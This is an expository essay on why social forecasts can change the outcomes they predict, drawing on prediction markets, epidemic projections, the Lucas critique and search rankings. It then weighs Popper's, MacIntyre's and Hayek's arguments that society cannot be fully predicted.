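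Nechepurenko's leading example is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, the odds of a withdrawal rose from about 19% before the debate of 27 June to about 50% the next day. Donors who saw those odds had also seen the debate or read about it, so researchers cannot separate their reaction to the odds from their reaction to Biden's performance. Nechepurenko does not claim that the market caused the panic.

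Nechepurenko proposes an index of how much influence a price change will have, calculated by multiplying measures of how persistent the change is, how one-sided the trading is and how many traders take part. Donald Trump's price rose by 11 cents after the debate but was only 2 cents up four hours later, which gives an index of about 0.15. It also rose by 11 cents after the attempt to assassinate him in July but stayed there, which gives 0.68. Nechepurenko had no data on trader concentration, so he assumed it was moderate. He also did not measure what donors or journalists did afterwards, so the link between the index and influence is still a hypothesis.

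A forecasting error in 2018 gives more direct evidence that one forecast can affect another. On the night of the US congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight's live model processed partial vote counts incorrectly and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50% and that yields on US government bonds jumped by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. The traders may have been following the faulty model, but they could also see the early counts and may have made the same mistake independently.

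Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ruled out this kind of explanation by moving prices at random. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a site where traders used play money that they could convert into charity donations. In some markets they bet until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in others until it fell by 5, and in the rest they did nothing. Their bets contained no information, so in an efficient market other traders should have quickly reversed the price changes.

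The initial gap of 10 points between the raised and lowered markets was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. One explanation is that traders learn from the price. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 40% chance, sees a price of 60%, and gives the price a weight of one quarter. Her new estimate is

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 40% = 45%

She will still bet against the price, but less than before. If all traders simply believed the price, nobody would correct it.

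Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate. In the first week, prices moved back by 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and by 17% in the others. They moved back by 47% when Metaculus also had a forecast for the question and by 23% when it did not, although this difference could be due to chance. Having a second forecast probably made traders rely less on the market price.

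These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where moving the price would cost more than 200 units of play money, worth $2 as a donation to charity. In a follow-up with 110 real-money markets, they moved each price by 4 points at an average cost of about $16 and again found a lasting difference. Moving the price of a presidential election on Polymarket would cost far more, but a journalist who quotes the odds of an obscure event may be quoting a price that someone could have moved for under $20.

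Traders can also try to change the event they bet on. Someone who buys 10,000 contracts at 10 cents each pays $1,000 and receives $10,000 if the event happens. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words such as "Bitcoin" and "staking", because people had bet on whether anyone would say them. The danger is greatest when one person controls the outcome and can bet in secret. It is smaller in a national election, because a trader would have to persuade thousands of voters to swing the result.

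### Trading rules that stop working and a formula that came true

A trading rule that predicts share prices should become less profitable once other investors know about it. If shares with some feature tend to rise in January, investors who learn this will buy them in December, and their price will rise before January.

In 2016, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 predictors of stock returns from academic papers. They compared each predictor's returns in three periods: the years covered by the original study, the years between the end of that data and publication, and the years after publication. Returns were 26% lower in the second period than in the first, and 58% lower in the third. A strategy that had earned 1% a month in the first period would thus have earned 0.74% in the second and 0.42% in the third.

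The middle period makes this design useful because few investors knew about a predictor before publication, so overfitting probably explains most of the first drop. The further drop of 32 percentage points is McLean and Pontiff's estimate of the effect of investors trading on the published research. Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which could have reduced the returns anyway. However, returns fell less among shares that are risky or expensive to trade, as expected if investors were exploiting the predictors mainly in other shares.

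Prices can also move towards those predicted by a theory that traders use. In 1973, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a way to calculate the price of an option, which is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) how prices on the new options exchange in Chicago at first often differed from those given by the formula. Traders then began to carry printed sheets of calculated prices, which they used to buy options that looked cheap and sell those that looked expensive, and market prices came closer to the calculated ones.

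*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) summarises MacKenzie's three levels of influence a model can have. People may simply use the model, their use of it may change what they do, or that use may make the world more like the model. MacKenzie named the third level "Barnesian performativity", after the sociologist Barry Barnes.

Since the stock market crash of October 1987, the option-pricing formula has been less accurate, and options that protect investors against a sharp fall have cost more than the basic formula implies. MacKenzie suggests that a trading technique derived from option theory may have made the crash worse, in which case using the theory eventually made it less accurate. His account rests on interviews and price records from one market. Prices might have approached the formula partly because trading became cheaper and traders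 gained experience, and he could not compare Chicago with the same market operating without the formula.

### Soros on booms and busts

The investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity focuses on mistakes that grow. As Patomäki (2019) explains it in *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*, beliefs and events influence each other, though beliefs do not fully determine events. In financial markets, this can drive beliefs further from reality until a boom turns into a bust, as in 2008.

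Banks that expect house prices to rise lend more freely. Buyers use the loans to bid prices up, which seems to confirm the banks' expectation, so the banks lend even more. Prices can keep rising for years while borrowers' incomes hardly change. When too many borrowers cannot repay, banks lend less and prices fall.

Soros extends Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy to false beliefs that look true only for a time. Merton's false rumour about a bank comes true and stays true, whereas a boom makes a false belief look true until falling prices discredit it. This is a reason to distrust a forecasting model that has done well only during a boom. But the theory does not predict when prices will turn, and almost any rise and fall fits it afterwards. Testing it would require identifying in advance which rising markets are booms of this kind.

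### Inflation, unemployment and the Lucas critique

A government can also destroy a pattern by relying on it. In the 1960s, many economists believed in a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, known as the Phillips curve. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that people would adjust their expectations if a government tried to exploit such a relation, an argument now called the Lucas critique.

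Suppose unemployment follows the rule

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

While people expect 2% inflation, unemployment is 4% in a year with 4% inflation. Firms mistake the higher prices of their products for strong demand and hire more workers. An economist with data from such years would find a reliable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and might advise the government to accept 4% inflation permanently in return for 4% unemployment.

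Once firms and workers come to expect 4% inflation, however, unemployment goes back to 5%. To bring it down to 4% again, the government would have to raise inflation to 6%, then to 8%, and so on. More data from the earlier years would not have revealed the problem, because expectations were stable in those years.

Charles Goodhart had made a similar point about Britain in 1975. The amount of money people held had followed incomes and interest rates fairly closely, so the authorities hoped to steer the economy by controlling the money supply. After reforms in 1971, banks competed for business and lent far more, and the relationship broke down. Goodhart's law is the claim that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. Heikki Patomäki doubts that Goodhart's example shows this, because the banks may have been responding to deregulation rather than to the attempt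 at control.

Patomäki also objects that Lucas's argument does not establish how far people will adjust. Lucas and his followers assumed that people understand policy well and respond predictably. Patomäki finds this implausible because people make mistakes. Researchers have to measure how much a relation changes in each case, and some economists have built models that try to detect these changes.

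An inflation forecast can push inflation in either direction. If a central bank forecasts higher inflation, workers may ask for higher wages and firms may raise prices, which makes the forecast come true. The bank may also raise interest rates, which pushes inflation down. Patomäki uses Richard Henshel's distinction between forecasts of a direction and forecasts of a number. If the self-fulfilling reaction is stronger than the opposing one, a forecast that inflation will rise becomes more accurate, but a forecast of exactly 4% may become less accurate because inflation overshoots to 5%.

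### Epidemic projections that people try to prevent

Changes in behaviour have an especially large effect in an epidemic because the effect compounds with each round of infections. Suppose there are 1,000 cases today and each infected person infects 2.5 others after five days. The table shows the number of new cases 30 days later, in the sixth round of infections, for different reductions in contact. It ignores immunity, which matters little this early.

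| Reduction in contacts | Infections per case | New cases in the sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 244,000 |
| 30% | 1.75 | 28,700 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 3,800 |
| 60% | 1 | 1,000 |

If a forecaster publishes a projection of 244,000 and people respond by halving their contacts, the projection will be 64 times too high, even though its assumptions about the virus were correct. It may still have served its purpose, which was to show what would happen if nobody acted.

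In September 2014, the CDC projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have up to 1.4 million Ebola cases, including unreported ones, by the following January if nothing changed. Governments and aid organisations then expanded treatment and safe burials, and the whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases. In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything, a scenario the team called unlikely. Britain went into lockdown a week later.

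Nobody knows how much these projections contributed. Britons were also watching hospitals in Italy fill up, and would have reacted to that without any model. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone data from the spring of 2020 to compare customer visits to American businesses on either side of borders between areas with different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of these. People therefore stayed away mostly by choice, but the study cannot separate fear caused by projections from fear caused by news of deaths.

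Forecasters can also excuse a bad model by saying that its forecast failed because people acted on it. They can test this explanation by putting the contacts people actually had into the original model. If contacts fell by half and there were about 4,000 new cases in the sixth round, the model in the table was good and the change in behaviour explains the error. If there were only 400 new cases, the model would have been wrong even with accurate data on contacts.

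Projections are easier to test when they state their assumptions. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to project the epidemic under the same sets of assumptions, for example about vaccination and restrictions. A government can use such scenarios to compare policies, and researchers can later judge the projections for the scenario that came closest to what people did. But a hospital deciding which scenario to prepare for also needs a forecast of behaviour, including how people will react when they see the projections.

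### Schools, police patrols and search results

Wisconsin public schools use an early warning system that predicts which pupils may fail to graduate, so that staff can help them. In 2023, Juan Perdomo and colleagues evaluated the system using nearly a decade of records and found that it ranked pupils accurately by risk. If the help had worked well, more of the pupils rated high-risk would have graduated, which would have made the predictions less accurate.

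To measure this, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off for a higher risk category. The two groups have nearly the same predicted risk, but the system flags only one of them, so any difference in their graduation rates should reflect the effect of the warning. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but the researchers could not rule out that they had no effect. Such uncertainty is common with this design because it relies on the pupils close to the cut-off. With 1,000 pupils on each side and a graduation rate of 70%, for example, the margin of error for the difference would be about 4 percentage points.

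Perdomo and colleagues also found that schools and districts differ so much that the state could target help just as efficiently if it chose pupils based on their school and district instead of individual predictions. The system's accuracy was therefore a poor measure of its usefulness.

Teachers' expectations can affect pupils even when the prediction behind them is invented. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes a 1960s experiment in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified children who would soon make remarkable progress. They had actually picked about 20% of the children at random. Eight months later, these children's IQ scores had risen significantly more than their classmates' scores. The gains were mostly in the youngest classes, and a 2005 review by Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded that such effects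 are real but usually small.

A crime prediction may affect only what the police record. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a month, and police normally record 30 in each. A model predicts more crime in the first district, the police send extra patrols there, and they now record 45. The prediction seems correct, although both districts still have the same number of burglaries, and a model retrained on these records would again predict more crime in the first district. A survey asking residents about burglaries would reveal the mistake. It would also show whether the patrols had prevented any crime, which might not be visible in the police records.

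A search ranking predicts which result the user wants, but it also influences what the user chooses, because users tend to click on whatever comes first. Celestine Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured this effect in 2024 with a browser extension that secretly rearranged volunteers' search results at random. When the extension moved a result down from first place, the result lost many of its clicks, although its content was the same. A search engine that learns from clicks must therefore correct for position, or it will treat the effect of its own ranking as evidence of quality.

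Rankings can affect clicks and final choices differently. Raluca Ursu analysed an experiment in which the travel site Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order. A higher position made people more likely to click on a hotel, but did not make those who clicked more likely to book it. Rankings may have more influence where people know little about the options. In experiments that Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published in 2015, biased search results shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, but many participants were Americans reading about an Australian election.

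### When a forecaster can ignore the reaction

Each way of estimating what would have happened without the forecast has a different weakness:

| Comparison | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People who see different forecasts at random | Danish poll experiment | Misses reactions by parties, donors and the press |
| Markets that researchers move at random | Bets on Manifold | Larger markets may behave differently |
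| Cases on either side of a cut-off | Wisconsin schools | Covers only cases near the cut-off |
| Before and after a rule or a publication | French exit polls, stock predictors | Something else may have changed too |
| A forecast that is wrong by accident | FiveThirtyEight in 2018 | Others may have made the same mistake |

Randomised experiments are the most reliable way to measure the effects of forecasts, but they often address a narrower question. If Nechepurenko is right that odds matter mainly because donors and journalists respond to them, an experiment that shows odds to individual voters will miss most of the effect. Researchers could measure more of it by publishing forecasts for some randomly chosen local elections and not for others, then comparing donations and news coverage as well as votes.

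A forecaster can usually ignore people's reaction to a forecast if it is much smaller than the forecast's ordinary error. This seems to be true of opinion polls. If opinion moves 0.14 points for each point of change in a published poll, a 5-point change moves it by about 0.7 points, whereas polls often miss by 2 or 3. But 0.7 points could decide a very close election, so a poll may affect who wins even when the pollster is right to leave the reaction out of the model.

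When people can profit from a forecast or save their lives by acting on it, their reaction is often too large to leave out of the forecast. The reaction can also change after researchers have measured it. Traders on a small prediction market might learn to distrust sudden price changes, and people who have seen several alarming projections fail might stop reducing their contacts. An estimate of the reaction from the last epidemic or election may then no longer hold, just as the relationship between search terms and flu drifted in Google Flu Trends.

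## Arguments that society cannot be predicted in principle

Better data or methods might have prevented some of the failures described in earlier sections. But several philosophers and social scientists have argued that no data or method could make society fully predictable. Their arguments rule out different kinds of prediction, and most apply more strongly to forecasts for the next century than to forecasts for next week.

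### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper opposed what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which a scientist can work out its next stages. Marxism was his main example. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued in outline:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
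3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history, and historicism fails.

Popper defended the second premise by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", a remark quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?* by naimisha_forest. To describe in 1957 exactly how the internet would work, someone would have needed knowledge that came only later. Popper admitted that this was not a proof, and in a later book he tried to prove that no person or machine can scientifically predict its own future results. For example, a computer that works out at noon what it will discover at one o'clock has made the discovery at noon.

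The second premise is more convincing for the content of a discovery than for its timing. For decades, chip makers planned for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, without knowing which inventions would make this possible. Forecasters can also estimate the chance that someone will solve a known mathematical problem this year without knowing the solution, but they cannot estimate the chance of a discovery that nobody has thought of.

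The conclusion is also too broad, because new knowledge affects some outcomes very little. Everyone who will be 60 in 2046 is already about 40, so a statistician can estimate their number fairly well from today's population and death rates. Popper himself wrote that his argument applied only to the extent that new knowledge might influence events, and that economists could still test their theories by predicting what happens under certain conditions.

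Karl Popper called an unconditional statement about the future a prophecy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought astronomers could prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, which is not true of a society. He also warned against mistaking a trend for a law, since a trend may end when the conditions behind it change.

The philosopher Richard Hudelson, defending Marx, replied in 1980 that Popper had not shown that laws of social development cannot exist or that people cannot know them. This is a fair objection, because a law could describe what happens as long as no important discovery intervenes. Popper's argument also depends on at least one long-range forecast, because his first premise is a generalisation about history that must remain true in the future to rule out predictions about it.

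Popper's followers disagree about how far to take the argument. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, vmasrani proposes waiting four years and then comparing the results of President Javier Milei's policies in Argentina with those expected, but reports that Brett Hall, another admirer of Popper, doubts that anyone can have expected results. Hall's view goes further than Popper's. Popper recommended small reforms that a government could correct if they went wrong, and a government has to expect something from a reform to notice that it has failed.

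### MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability

In chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre attacked the claim of managers and officials that social science gives them laws for controlling society. He cited a 1975 study that found that sophisticated economic forecasts for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that growth would equal its average over the past ten years. He gave four reasons why social life will always be partly unpredictable: invention, undecided choices, strategy and chance.

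MacIntyre takes his argument about invention from Popper. Someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel has to explain what a wheel is, and has therefore invented it. MacIntyre limits the argument to radically new ideas. A flying machine does not count, because it combines two familiar ideas, a bird and a machine. But a wheel could be described as a slice of a rolling log with an axle, so it isn't clear which inventions are radical enough.

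MacIntyre also appealed to a 1936 theorem by the logician Alonzo Church, which shows that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre inferred that no program could identify even some of the unproved statements that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This does not follow, because a program could list thousands of sums of 50-digit numbers that nobody has worked out, and anyone with a computer could then prove them. Church's theorem also doesn't prevent a program from giving good probabilities for harder statements.

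MacIntyre argues that each person's uncertainty about their own decisions makes other people less predictable too. A woman who is still deciding whether to accept a job cannot predict which option she will choose. A friend might be able to, but he cannot predict the decisions he has not yet made himself, and one of these may affect hers.

This matters little if the forecaster has no influence on the people in the data. A researcher who studies old phone records does not change where the phones' owners go next. People can also put probabilities on their own choices. A man who bought coffee on 95 of the last 100 mornings can be fairly sure about tomorrow. The argument has more force when the forecaster is powerful. A central bank that forecasts inflation has to make assumptions about interest rates it has not yet set. Norway's central bank publishes a forecast of its own rate and revises it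 as the economy changes.

Strategy makes prediction difficult because opponents try to predict each other while remaining unpredictable. Suppose a footballer scores 90% of penalties when the goalkeeper dives the wrong way and 60% when the goalkeeper dives the correct way. The goalkeeper could exploit any habit, so the footballer does best to choose left or right at random, and so does the goalkeeper. Nobody can correctly predict the direction of a kick more than half the time, even with a record of every earlier kick. But anyone who knows these scoring rates can predict that the footballer will score about 75% of the penalties.

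Real conflicts are harder to forecast than games because the people involved hide information and nobody knows in advance who will take part. MacIntyre describes a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg that a fairly good player can win for the Confederates, although their general, Robert E. Lee, lost the real battle. Unlike Lee, the player knows from the start which units will arrive and where the fighting will happen.

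MacIntyre gives another example, a computer simulation of the Vietnam War published in 1968. It used official American statistics, some of which the military had falsified, and the Tet Offensive, a surprise attack that year, upset its predictions. The researchers suggested that future models could include the factors behind the offensive. MacIntyre thought this missed the point, because nobody can list in advance everything that may matter in such a war.

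His last source of unpredictability is chance. King William III of England died in 1702 after his horse stumbled on a molehill, and no plan can allow for every accident of this kind. Such accidents mostly cancel out in a city's yearly crime total, but they can be decisive when a single ruler makes the decisions or a crowd is close to rioting.

These arguments do not assume that human behaviour lacks causes. MacIntyre imagined computers that compete, exchange information and make decisions. Engineers could explain the machines' every movement, yet the machines could not predict one another's strategies or the next power cut. MacIntyre wrote that he could not make sense of the idea that a genius might one day make the unpredictable predictable, but he did not claim to have proved that prediction is impossible.

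He also listed four things that keep social life partly predictable:

- **Shared schedules and expectations.** The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.
- **Statistical regularities**, such as more colds in winter. People can use these without knowing their causes.
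- **Regularities of nature**, such as the effects of snowstorms and malnutrition.
- **Social causes**, such as the effect of class on education in Britain and Germany.

MacIntyre thought even the best generalisations about society would always have exceptions, and that nobody could state exactly when they apply. According to one theory, for example, revolutions follow a period of rising expectations and then sharp disappointment. Critics pointed to Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 as counterexamples, but social scientists continued to use the theory. MacIntyre also suggested keeping careful records of forecasting errors to learn how much chance matters in different areas of life. The later studies of retweets and births did something similar.

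### Hayek on patterns and particulars

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the outcome of a complex process such as a market depends on more facts about individuals than anyone can collect, so a theory can predict the general pattern of events but not particular events. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he used the example of a ball game between players of similar skill. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can find this out.

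In the Music Lab experiment, a researcher could have predicted that showing download counts would make the songs' popularity more unequal in every new group of listeners, but not which song would be the most popular.

Hayek's second premise concerns what people can find out, so new technology could weaken it. Phones now record the locations of millions of people, data that nobody could have collected in 1974. But some facts do not exist until the process is under way. A shopper may not know what she would pay for a coat until she sees it next to a cheaper one, so no database can hold her answer before then.

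The line between a pattern and a particular is also unclear. A city's crime total for next year is one particular number, but it may be easy to predict. A prediction of a pattern can also be so vague that no result would contradict it. Hayek answered that a useful theory rules out some outcomes. The theory of evolution does not predict which species will appear, but it rules out horses suddenly giving birth to foals with wings.

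### When people adopt the categories used to describe them

The sociologist Anthony Giddens pointed out that social scientists, unlike chemists, study subjects who have their own interpretations of what they do and who may adopt the researchers' ideas. "Social class", for example, is a research concept that many people now use to describe themselves. Giddens called this two-way relationship the "double hermeneutic", from a word for interpretation. If people use a concept to decide how to live, the behaviour it describes may change.

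The philosopher Ian Hacking called a similar process a looping effect. His best-known example is multiple personality, a diagnosis that was very rare before the 1970s. As it became better known, more patients showed the symptoms. Early patients typically had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was about 17. Psychiatrists then had to revise their description of the condition, which again changed what patients and doctors expected. Doctors looking harder for the condition may explain some of the increase, but that would also make the numbers from different years hard to compare.

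A change in what a diagnosis means differs from the reactions to forecasts that Merton and Morgenstern described. A pollster's forecast and the election result are both shares of the vote, and the proof that some published forecast can come true depends on this common scale. If the meaning of a diagnosis changes, a forecast of how many people will have it in ten years may refer to a different group from the one that doctors eventually count.

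People can also react without any forecast. Michelson argues that the deciding factor is whether people know that someone is studying them. Google's users, for example, might behave differently after hearing that the company had dropped its motto "don't be evil", even if they knew nothing about its research. By contrast, a researcher who keeps accidentally stepping on a traffic light's cable while counting cars changes the traffic, but not because the drivers know about the study.

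Michelson also distinguishes a change in the data from a change in behaviour. Suppose 10,000 people in a town feel low every winter and 20% of them search for "depression". After a health campaign, 40% do, so the number who search doubles from 2,000 to 4,000, although as many people feel low as before. If some of them then see a doctor and recover, the campaign has also changed how people feel. A researcher who has only the search data cannot tell these effects apart.

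Some categories are more stable than labels for illnesses and identities. The law defines a valid vote, and the definition of a death has changed little. Looping effects are also harder to measure than the effect of one forecast, because researchers cannot easily keep a comparison group from encountering a word in everyday use.

### The critics of big data and the social physicists

In 2012 danah boyd and Kate Crawford argued that large datasets lose their meaning when researchers take them out of context. Phone data may show that someone spends more time with colleagues than with a spouse, but this does not make the colleagues more important.

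*The limits of computation* (Törnberg and Törnberg, 2018) broadens this argument. Platforms decide what users can do and what the data record, and the meaning of the same click varies between groups and over time. Patterns in the data therefore come from people and platforms together, and researchers should not treat them as natural laws of society. For example, Twitter users originally passed on posts by an informal convention. Twitter then turned this convention into a button, and the many identical clicks that followed looked to researchers like behaviour spreading through a network.

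This objection is stronger than platform drift, because the platform would partly produce the pattern even if the company never changed anything. But it does not rule out accurate forecasts, and a company that controls the button may even predict its use better than anyone could predict ordinary conversation. Törnberg and Törnberg accept that online behaviour may be predictable, and write that digital life is becoming easier to count but harder to interpret. Their claim that meanings now change faster than they used to is less well supported, because they rely mainly on earlier social theory and do not measure the speed of change.

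Kertész and colleagues accept much of this criticism in their October 2026 manifesto for social physics. They write that what counts as a "friend" or a "share" depends on a platform's design and business model, and that researchers have sometimes mistaken a platform's users for a whole nation. They recommend checking digital data against surveys, interviews and local knowledge. They say they aim to find "scope-qualified regularities", patterns that hold under stated conditions, instead of permanent laws of society.

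Some attempts to predict social behaviour have succeeded. People in a very dense crowd have little room to choose their movements, and the crowd can flow somewhat like grains of sand. Engineers already use models of such crowds to plan emergency routes in theatres and stadiums. These models apply when people are packed closely together, which is a fairly clear condition.

The manifesto conflicts with MacIntyre's view that nobody can say exactly when a social generalisation applies. The crowd models suggest that researchers sometimes can, at least where physical limits leave people few choices. But Google's engineers did not know that their flu model would work in ordinary winters and fail in the spring of 2009. Researchers could test the manifesto's approach by publishing each regularity with the conditions under which it should hold, then checking whether it later fails only outside those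 conditions. If they add a new condition after every failure, no evidence can count against the regularity.

### What the arguments leave open

Most forecasters only need to beat a baseline over a limited period, which doesn't require a law of history. De Unánue and Sobrino make this point about public agencies' models. Such a model has to work in one place next month, on the cases the agency will see, and improve on what the agency does now. They cite a project to reduce jailing before trial, which researchers judged against the court service's existing rule for setting priorities.

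A simple calculation shows why the period matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that an invention, a war or a new law makes a model useless. The chance that the model still works after t years is

0.95ᵗ

If unknown inventions had a constant 5% chance per year of upsetting a forecast, the chance that none had done so would be 99.9% after a week, 95% after a year, 60% after ten years and 8% after fifty. The real risk is not constant, and nobody can estimate it well for a kind of event that has never happened. But a forecaster can often ignore unknown inventions when predicting next week's flu cases, though not when predicting the economy of 2076.

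Popper's argument remains strong against detailed forecasts of the distant future, which were his target. Hayek's argument also still holds, because it allows for predicting patterns, though better data can make some particular events predictable. Accidents and choices people have not yet made usually just make a short-range forecast less certain, unless a few powerful people or a crowd near its tipping point can greatly amplify their effects. Changing categories are mainly a problem over years, since a forecaster can keep updating a model as people start to use words differently.

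Strategic concealment makes prediction harder even over very short periods. An army that plans to attack tomorrow has more reason to hide its plans than one that may attack in ten years, and it can plant false information in the data. An analyst can still estimate a probability from how often such attacks have happened, but that may be little help in predicting whether one will happen tomorrow.

Törnberg and Törnberg's objection concerns what a forecast is about, so it does not depend on time either. A researcher may predict very accurately how often people will share political posts next week without learning whether those people agree with the posts, or what people who never use the platform believe.
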